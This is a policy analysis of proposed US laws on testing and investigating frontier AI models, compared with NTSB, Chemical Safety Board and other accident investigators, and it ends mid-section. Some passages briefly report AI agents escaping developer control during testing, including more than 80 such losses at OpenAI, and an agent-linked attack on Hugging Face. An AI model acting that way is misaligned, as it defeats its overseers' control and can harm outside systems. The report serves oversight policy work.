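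A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would work out how to measure which capabilities are dangerous enough to count. NIST, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, CISA and the NSA would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would need top secret clearances and could not vote on matters that directly benefited their employers. The board would also recommend security practices, such as ways to assess the risk from a developer's own staff.

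NIST would keep a registry of frontier models available to the public. Companies would have to register a model before releasing it, but could argue that it didn't belong in the registry. The board would have 120 days to hold its first meeting, but the bill doesn't set a later start date for the access duty, so companies might at first have to decide for themselves whether their models were covered.

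AISC would also run a test-bed, a secure environment where outsiders could test unreleased models. A power company, for example, could use it to check whether a new model could break into its control systems, and fix any weaknesses before the model's release. The bill provides no money for the test-bed and instead directs the NSA to use resources provided under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which is no longer in force.

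### Fines, voluntary guidance and the lack of a subpoena

A company that breaks the access rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model is available without the NSA's security guidance. The bill sets no maximum. Over 30 days, the minimum fine would be $3 million. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the 30-day minimum would be less than one day's revenue. The fine doesn't apply to a company that gives access on time but fails to register.

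Many violators might pay nothing, because the Attorney General would first have to notify the company and give it seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A company might release a model on April 1 without telling the NSA and receive a notice on April 24. If it complied by April 30, it would apparently owe nothing for those 30 days. It would probably have to wait another 21 days before selling the model again, which might hurt the company more than the fine would have.

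The tests would lead only to guidance from the NSA Director "to inform voluntary vendor actions", and the company could ignore it. If the NSA found on day 20 that a model could shut down a power grid, the company could still release it the next day. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, called the arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It also noted that the bill doesn't specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days, or how to settle a disagreement over the results.

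The bill grants no subpoena power. AISC would get the model and whatever it needed to run it, but couldn't demand training records, emails or interviews with staff. The Attorney General could probably get some documents in a lawsuit over a missed deadline, but that lawsuit would be about access and wouldn't examine why a model malfunctioned.

This matters most for the bill's database of AI incidents. Within a year, NIST would have to set up a way for companies, researchers and others to report incidents voluntarily, along with a public database that generally leaves out the names of those affected. The definition of a safety incident includes events that materially increase a danger without causing harm, so many near-misses would count. NIST would also have to identify each incident's causes, including how people had operated or misused the system, but it would have to rely on public information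 and whatever people chose to send. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, NIST could have asked OpenAI for its logs but could not have required the company to provide them.

The strongest argument for Warner's bill is that a developer could no longer avoid testing by falling out with the administration or declining to take part. The duty would also be predictable, unlike the June directive against Anthropic. One drawback is that the NSA would hold the weights of every leading American model. The access clause doesn't limit how long the agency could keep them or bar it from using the models for its own hacking. The bill requires agencies to review whether the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose can handle flaws in AI systems, but this review would not resolve the NSA's conflict of interest.

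King & Spalding thought in July that the bill, S. 5061, was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. Nothing since then suggests otherwise. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which should help a new version, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Two other bills on the NSA's role

The Senate Intelligence Committee has approved a weaker version of Warner's test-bed. Section 704 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have AISC run a test-bed for private and academic researchers, but would allow testing of unreleased commercial models only "with the consent of the vendors". AISC would gain no new power over developers. Much of the section's wording matches Warner's bill. The committee sent the intelligence bill to the full Senate in May. It could still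 pass as part of the annual defense bill, as the last two intelligence bills did, so this may be the most likely near-term change to AISC's duties.

The American AI Security Act goes further than Warner's bill. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

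This would keep a company from ignoring a serious warning, but it would be close to a licensing system, which Executive Order 14409 specifically rules out. It would also make the NSA's recommendations effectively binding, and the agency would be judging products that it also wants to use. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill was still with two House committees as of the last report.

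### A budget and a legal home for CAISI

The first of the main proposals for CAISI was the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on June 4. FedScoop reported that the draft would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. CAISI would continue to evaluate models and develop voluntary standards, and large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government.

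The draft would also require frontier developers to have a licensed outside auditor. According to Transformer, one section would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and supervise the auditors. CAISI would gain its first real regulatory power, the power to decide who is qualified to inspect a frontier developer, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

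Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced the whole draft. One reason is that it would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which many Democrats opposed. The sponsors turned to passing it in pieces, but Obernolte hasn't given up on a larger deal. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill, including the $100 million a year for CAISI, before January 3, about six weeks later.

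The AI Security and Innovation Act, the most modest proposal, would give CAISI a basis in law and authorize $20 million for it, twice its current appropriation but only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers tried to add more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the act would let CAISI do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better".

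The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST, either for another Commerce Department office or to become a separate agency within the department. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which may sometimes conflict with warning people about a profitable product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. But moving would take time, and CAISI could lose staff who prefer a scientific agency to a security one.

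The House has not yet voted on the bill, which the committee approved on June 25, as Roll Call reported. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, though it wouldn't give the center a right to test anything. That protection seems worth having even if Congress later passes a stronger bill.

### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on auditing and transparency. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as the legislative text for one part of their earlier draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees that day.

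The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors, known as independent verification organizations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't mention CAISI. The center could end up reporting to the new under secretary, or it could lose the most important part of its field to another office.

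The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would impose stricter duties on larger developers. The strictest apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. A verifier could lose its license if models it had checked turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a good reason to report safety problems, even though developers are their clients.

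A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

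Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day per violation. Other violations would cost up to $1 million a day. Willfully violating an order would be a crime.

The orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use a secret export control letter for that purpose, although it might argue that a letter about foreign espionage rested on different grounds. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, which would fix much of what was wrong with the June directive.

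Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods faster than Congress can update a law. But auditors could also compete by being easy on their clients. The standard they apply is also vague. A developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree widely about both. The summary lists no subpoena power for the under secretary, so the government would depend heavily on what verifiers and developers reported.

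Trahan is rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### OpenAI's proposal for required evaluations

OpenAI published its own plan on June 3, a day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reported that the company wants the law to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend ways to reduce any risks but would not "approve or block deployments". Federal agencies would stop buying products built on unevaluated models for use in sensitive settings. Developers would also have to undergo annual outside audits and protect whistleblowers.

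Under this approach, CAISI would no longer have to ask permission to test a model, and companies would not have to fear that an official might hold up a release for political reasons. Choosing CAISI also keeps the work in an agency that doesn't use models for spying. But OpenAI wrote that a lack of government capacity should not delay a release. If CAISI had the staff to test only two of five models due out in the same month, companies could presumably release the other three untested. The plan's value therefore depends a lot on CAISI's budget.

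Analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CSO Online that the plan would produce evidence about models but not necessarily accountability. He also worried that large developers would help write rules that smaller ones had to follow. CSO Online described the duty to report incidents as covering deployed models, but the Hugging Face attack five weeks later mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not deployed. The proposal has not become a bill, although several bills contain similar ideas.

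### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test frontier models, disclose the findings and pay for independent evaluations. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The threshold, similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

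The main difference is that the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so, and no other agency could suspend a model at all. The department would get the new powers, and accounts of the draft describe no special role for CAISI or AISC.

Many safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, set out three main complaints:

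- Evaluators would not need a license and could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
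- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators later.

Hashim concluded that the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That's probably right about speed, since the export control letter took Fable offline within five hours, while a judge who needed a detailed case might take days. But after that episode a company would naturally want a judge involved, and people outside AI companies might too.

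Bullock made a similar point in comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He wrote that weaker emergency powers might make sense for someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. He also preferred its rules on auditors' access to information, though he thought they might raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The complaint about unlicensed evaluators is harder to answer, because a license wouldn't give an official the power to shut down a model.

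Anthropic has partly accepted the criticism. The company promised to revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. No member of Congress seems to have introduced the draft.

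### A plan for a larger national center

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into a much bigger body called CAISI+. The memo estimates that this would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year after that. It uses figures from mid-2025, so some of these costs are probably out of date.

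Much of the setup money would go to a secure computing facility, cut off from outside networks, where 80 to 150 technical staff could run models from their weights. It would need only about 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than developers use for training. The difficult part is protecting the facility against foreign governments, and the memo says CAISI+ shouldn't host models at all if it can't do that. The same test is worth applying to Warner's bill, which would have the NSA collect weights almost immediately, though the NSA has much more experience keeping secrets.

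The director of CAISI+ would advise the president on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. That might have been useful in June, when CAISI's experts had little influence over the decision on Fable. The director would need special hiring powers and would have to offer higher salaries to compete with AI companies for staff.

The federation suggests that the White House study whether CAISI+ needs a right to test models, a system for reporting incidents and "related subpoena authorities", then report to Congress. It does not itself recommend new legal powers. The memo's target of full capacity by early 2027 can no longer be met. The plan is still a think tank's proposal, though the $100 million a year in Obernolte and Trahan's draft falls within the memo's range for annual costs.

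### The proposals compared

The table combines the Great American AI Act draft with the FRONTIER Act, which developed its provisions on auditors.

| Proposal | Who tests | Is access required? | Who can demand evidence | Who can stop a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner)** | AISC, plus outside users of its test-bed | Yes, 21 days before release, including weights | AISC can demand the model and the files to run it; nobody gets a subpoena | Nobody, if the company gives access on time | At least $100,000 a day |
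| **Senate intelligence bill, section 704** | Researchers using AISC's test-bed | No, the developer must consent | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| **American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler)** | NSA | Yes, for a review of 30 to 60 days | NSA, for information on training, tests and release plans | NSA in effect, through its recommendations | A delayed or blocked release |
| **AI Security and Innovation Act** | CAISI | No | Nobody; a study would consider new powers | Nobody | None |
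| **Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act** | Licensed private verifiers; CAISI continues its voluntary tests | Yes, for verifiers of the largest developers | Verifiers | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order |
| **OpenAI's proposal** | CAISI, plus outside auditors | Yes, before public release | CAISI and auditors, as far as their reviews require | Nobody | Loss of some federal sales |
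| **Anthropic's draft** | Unlicensed private evaluators | Yes, for evaluators | Evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A court-ordered suspension |
| **Federation of American Scientists' plan** | CAISI+ | Not at first; a study would consider it | Nobody at first; a study would consider subpoenas | Nobody | None |

None of these bills clearly gives CAISI or AISC subpoena power. Those that require access to a company's records mostly give it to private auditors, who would check the developer's precautions but might never investigate a particular accident. The ROOT CAUSE Act would leave accident investigations to a separate board.

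### Cost, delay and state law

The sums are small by the standards of the AI industry but large for NIST. Funding of $100 million a year for three years would total $300 million, while setting up CAISI+ and running it for three years would cost $356 million even on the federation's lowest estimates. An authorization only permits spending, so appropriators could still give CAISI $10 million a year. Private auditors would spare the government some of the expense by charging developers, but officials would need enough expertise to tell good auditors from bad ones, and a badly funded CAISI might approve almost anyone.

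The burden on companies depends mostly on which ones are covered. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds as a way to spare small developers. Warner's definition has no minimum size, so a startup could be covered if it modified an open-weight model to make it much better at hacking. Covering that startup is reasonable for security, since the danger doesn't depend on the company's revenue, but it would find the paperwork harder to manage than Google would.

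Delay is a more serious objection to the NSA bills. CAISI estimated in July that the best Chinese open-weight model was about four months behind an American one in cyber capability. A 60-day review could use up half of a lead that size. The loss would usually be smaller, because a company can prepare for a launch, sell older models and continue research during the review. Warner's 21-day review would cause less delay but may be too short to find a well-hidden problem. Neither bill would let the NSA examine a model during training.

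A bill is most likely to fail because of disagreement over whether it should override state AI laws. Developers want one set of rules, and some members of Congress won't support new federal duties unless they replace state ones. Opponents fear that Congress would replace state laws with a weak federal standard and then fail to update it. Warner's bill avoids the dispute by leaving state AI safety laws in place.

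The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now cover. Unlike California's law, it would count a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody dies or is injured, so OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the Act. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the law. General laws would still apply, so California could probably continue its public nuisance case.

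Trahan's new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. That would answer states' main objection but remove much of what developers hoped to gain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan support for mandatory risk-management rules for frontier models, but warned that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

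## How existing federal accident investigators get evidence

Congress has given some federal accident investigators the power to subpoena evidence that companies hold about their own accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transportation accidents, has this power, as does the Chemical Safety Board. Congress also let NIST, CAISI's parent agency, subpoena records after a building collapse. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order, could only ask companies to cooperate. None of these bodies can force a company to adopt a safety measure.

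| Investigator | Who sits on it | Can it compel evidence? | What happens to its recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NTSB** | Five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate | Yes, and it can go to court itself | The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days |
| **Chemical Safety Board** | Five technical experts, appointed the same way for five-year terms | Yes | The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the labor secretary must reply within 180 days |
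| **Cyber Safety Review Board** | Federal officials and private-sector experts | No | Nobody has a legal duty to reply |
| **National Construction Safety Team** | Experts chosen by NIST's director, at least one from NIST | Yes, but the Attorney General has to go to court | NIST promotes them and reports to Congress on progress |

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but is more selective about other kinds of transportation. It investigates freight train accidents that kill someone or cause significant property damage, and it chooses which highway crashes to examine. It can also investigate accidents that are catastrophic or point to a recurring problem. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year. The board had 416 employees in September 2025 and an annual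 budget of $145 million.

The U.S. Code lets the National Transportation Safety Board put witnesses under oath and subpoena testimony and evidence from anywhere in the country. The board can also order transportation companies to answer written questions. If someone disobeys, it can sue in federal court without waiting for the Attorney General, which could matter if an accident embarrassed the administration.

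Investigators rarely need to go that far, because most companies want to take part. Under the "party system", the NTSB invites organizations with useful expertise, such as the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, to join the fact-finding. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part by right. The parties' specialists work in groups led by NTSB investigators, for example to take apart an engine or decode flight data. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. Its rules bar lawyers and insurers from representing a party.

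A manufacturer's engineers may know the aircraft better than anyone, but their employer could be liable for the crash. One safeguard is that the parties to an investigation have different interests, so an airline has good reason to point out a manufacturer's mistake. The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, it found that Boeing had given reporters unreleased details about the NTSB's investigation of a door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX 9. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any records it needed.

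The door plug case also showed the limits of a subpoena. The NTSB wanted to know who had removed the plug at the factory, but Boeing couldn't find any record of the work, and the security camera footage no longer existed.

The public can generally get the NTSB's records on request. The board can reveal a trade secret if doing so is necessary to protect health and safety, but it must first let the company comment. It can't release cockpit audio, though it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript.

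Section 1154 of title 49 bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages. This lets the board say plainly what went wrong without deciding who pays. The bar doesn't cover the investigators' separate factual reports, so a victim's family can show a jury the flight data but not the board's conclusion about the cause.

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the new Transportation Department, which was awkward because the board often had to judge the FAA, another part of the department. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974. No other agency can require approval of its budget requests or testimony before they go to Congress. Despite this independence, President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

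### The midair collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342 near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators recovered flight recorders from both aircraft and also had radar data and air traffic control recordings.

In March 2025, before issuing its final report, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever planes were using a particular runway. In the final report, about a year after the crash, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to a runway approach and for failing to act on earlier warnings. Investigators who worked for the transportation secretary, who oversees the FAA, might have found it harder to blame the agency.

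The report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and Congress then argued over how to put them into law. The Senate's ROTOR Act took up a longstanding NTSB recommendation on ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support. House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they revised after several weeks of meetings with the NTSB.

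In late March, the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) concluded that the new text would address the board's recommendations once agencies had carried out the required actions. The House still had to vote on the text, and the two chambers had to settle their differences. Congress had not agreed on a fix 14 months after the crash, even though the cause was well documented and the investigation was done by perhaps the most respected agency of its kind.

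### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990. Lawmakers modeled the board's structure and powers on the NTSB's, according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*. The board's budget in recent years has been roughly $14 million, about a tenth of the NTSB's.

Under the statute reproduced in its *Legislative Authority*, the Chemical Safety Board investigates accidental chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. It must investigate if a release seriously injured a member of the public, or could have caused a number of deaths or injuries among the public. The board can also study a hazard that hasn't yet caused an accident.

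The US Chemical Safety Board can subpoena witnesses and records, demand written answers from companies that handle extremely hazardous substances, and enter the site of a serious accident to inspect equipment and take samples. It can also use the EPA's powers to gather information.

A dispute with ExxonMobil tested how far these powers reach. In 2015 an explosion at the company's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of debris close to a unit containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The acid didn't escape, but the board wanted to know what would have happened if it had. ExxonMobil withheld some of the information, arguing that the acid unit was outside the investigation.

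EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases* reported that a federal appeals court sided with the board. The court reasoned that the board's duty to investigate the "circumstances" of an accident covers its effects as well as its causes. The ruling came in 2019, more than four years after the explosion. When a company fights a subpoena in court, the evidence may arrive too late to help prevent the next accident.

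The board has to publish its findings, and no other agency or court can review its reports. It keeps business information confidential if a company shows that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Other federal officials can still see that information, and the board can't use this rule to withhold records from Congress. As with the NTSB, the board's conclusions can't be used as evidence in a suit for damages. The EPA and the Labor Department can reject its recommendations, but they have to explain why in writing.

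The 1990 law also told the board to issue a rule requiring companies to report accidental releases. The board did so only in 2020, after a court ordered it to. Until then, it had learned about accidents largely from other agencies and news reports. The federal rule on reporting cyber incidents is also late, so the duties in an AI reporting law should probably start on a fixed date, even if the agency hasn't finished its rule.

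### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to review significant cyber incidents and recommend improvements. The board could not compel anyone to cooperate. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order and later served on the board, described its work in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025).

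The board finished three reviews. One covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and another the hacking group Lapsus$. The third and most important examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials' accounts.

Microsoft cooperated with that review, which found that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told employees to put security ahead of other priorities. The case is the best evidence that an investigator without subpoena power can get results from a powerful company. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government, and a company with less to lose might have refused to cooperate.

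The review also found that Microsoft had left a public mistake uncorrected. In September 2023, the company published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained a key that let them forge logins. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, and it no longer had logs that might have shown this.

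Drawing members from industry gave the board expertise, but members often had to step aside because of their ties to the companies involved. Greene suggested letting the board add temporary voting members for particular cases.

Because the board sent its recommendations to the homeland security secretary through CISA's director, many companies saw it as part of CISA. In late 2024, the board began reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telecommunications companies, while CISA was still helping the victims. Some companies feared that whatever they told CISA would reach the board. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not, and later argued that the board should be separate from CISA and should not begin a review while an attack is still under way.

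Greene also wanted the board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps with officials outside the board approving each use. He expected companies would rarely resist if they knew the power existed. He addressed this proposal to the administration, but only Congress can create a new subpoena power.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which never finished its Salt Typhoon review. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quoted a memo that described the aim as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals also emptied the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

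In September 2025, Greene had some hope that the administration would appoint new members, because it had left Biden's order in place. It apparently hasn't appointed any. Rosenzweig (2026) wrote in *Quo iisti CSRB?* on November 20 that the country still had no such board. That month, outages had hit Microsoft Outlook, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA's classified internal network. Some people suspected that AI, or the rush to fix flaws that AI had found, was responsible. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem and the transportation secretary blamed a failed router, but no independent body could check either explanation.

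*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered a bill that month to create a replacement, apparently the ROOT CAUSE Act. If Congress passed it, a future administration could leave seats empty but could not abolish the board without another act of Congress.

### The National Construction Safety Team Act

NIST already has the kind of investigative power that CAISI lacks, but only for buildings. Congress granted this power in the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center. NIST described its new powers as modeled on those of the NTSB.

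The U.S. Code lets NIST's director send a team after a building failure that caused substantial loss of life or had significant potential to cause it. The team should arrive within 48 hours if possible. In practice, NIST first sends experts to collect initial information, and the director then decides whether to order a full investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse*. NIST opened a full investigation after a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, killing 98 people.

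Under the U.S. Code, a team can enter the site, inspect design and maintenance records, and test or remove pieces of the building. Only the director can sign a subpoena. If the recipient ignores it, the director must rely on the Attorney General to enforce it in court, which gives the Justice Department more influence than it has over an NTSB case.

Under the act, a NIST team's investigation generally has priority over other federal investigations and civil suits. The exceptions are NTSB investigations and, if the Attorney General decides that a crime may have caused the failure, law enforcement investigations. The NIST team can continue its own work in either case. Clear priorities would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, when several parties were questioning OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation in September, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give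 federal cybersecurity agencies more information, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

The U.S. Code requires the team to publish its report within 90 days of completing the investigation, but it sets no deadline for completing the investigation. The last of the World Trade Center reports came out in 2008. NIST must withhold information that might endanger public safety. It also withholds safety information that companies volunteer if the information isn't directly related to the failure and publishing it would discourage others from volunteering information. A separate law bars the use of the reports in suits for damages.

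NIST then has to review the recommendations, support further research and encourage others to adopt them. Under the U.S. Code, the act gives NIST no power to require building standards or codes. Its investigations have still influenced building codes. After the World Trade Center reports, the private organization that writes the country's main model building code added a requirement for an extra stairway in many very tall buildings. The requirement becomes law where a state or city adopts the code.

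The act shows that Congress has been willing to give a standards agency subpoena power. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is also CAISI's acting director. He can subpoena an architect for building plans if a roof collapses on a data center's staff, but he can't subpoena an AI developer for logs if a model shuts down a hospital's computers.

### Which features carry over to AI

Plane crashes and AI incidents differ most in where the evidence is. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders that FAA rules require airliners to carry, and the FAA has radar data and recordings that the airline doesn't control. An AI incident may leave only logs and model weights on the developer's own servers. Hugging Face had logs of the attack on its systems, but when an agent misbehaves entirely inside a developer's laboratory, there may be no outside records.

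Subpoena power would also help investigate AI incidents, but it would be much less useful without a duty to keep records, as Boeing's missing paperwork and Microsoft's missing logs show. A useful record of an AI test would include the exact version of the model, its instructions, its written reasoning, the tools it used and any alerts that staff received. Developers would also have to keep these records long enough for someone to discover the incident, which has taken months in some recent cases.

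Digital records are also easier to alter than wreckage. A developer could give investigators a cryptographic hash of its logs soon after an incident, so that they could later detect any change. The hash wouldn't show whether the logs were complete when it was made.

The NTSB can't repeat a crash, but AI investigators with a model's weights and a copy of the test environment could run the same model many times. They could remove one instruction or turn on one monitor and see whether the behavior changed. Models don't always respond the same way twice, so finding rare behavior would take many runs. If an agent attacks an outside system in one run out of 1,000, investigators would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an attack in 100 runs, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. They would probably need to use the developer's hardware or have a lot of computing power of their own.

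Only part of the party system would work for AI investigations. An AI investigator would need the developer's engineers, who know how the model and its training software work. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside organizations have already worked together on an investigation, as FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* described, but no neutral agency was in charge. The parties would find it harder to check one another than in aviation, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Rival developers would have the expertise, but letting them examine a competitor's unreleased model would expose that competitor's trade secrets. Independent testing groups are probably a better choice.

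The NTSB's practice of investigating every aviation accident would be difficult to copy, because an investigator could hardly open a full case for each of the 80 or more times that OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. But a threshold based on deaths or injuries would miss the Hugging Face attack, as California's reporting law did. The Chemical Safety Board's approach, which also considers the harm an accident could have caused, seems more suitable. Investigators would have to judge what a model might have done next, and developers would sometimes dispute their judgment, as ExxonMobil disputed the board's.

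Keeping investigators' reports out of lawsuits could make companies more candid, but the usual wording might protect them less than they hoped. The laws for the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board bar the use of reports in suits for damages. California's case against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and court orders, so a similarly worded AI law might not keep an investigator's report out of it. Prosecutors and plaintiffs could still get the underlying logs. That is reasonable, since an investigation shouldn't give a company a way to hide evidence, but the company's lawyers will still tell employees to be careful.

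The publication rules should work well for AI with few changes. An investigator could treat a model's transcripts somewhat like cockpit recordings, publishing the parts that explain an incident and withholding the rest. NIST's duty to withhold dangerous information would cover a transcript with instructions for attacking a power grid.

Recommendations are harder to apply to AI, because the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board can address theirs to regulators with the power to act, and no federal agency has that kind of general authority over frontier AI. A duty to reply within 90 or 180 days would help only if Congress placed it on someone who could make changes, such as the developers.

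## How an investigative body would divide work with the two centers

Two bills before Congress would create a federal board to investigate cyber incidents that involve AI, and several researchers have proposed a broader investigative body. Published accounts of these plans don't explain how such a body would work with CAISI and AISC. The centers' existing duties suggest a fairly natural way to divide the work, though Congress would have to fill some gaps.

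### Proposals for an AI incident investigator

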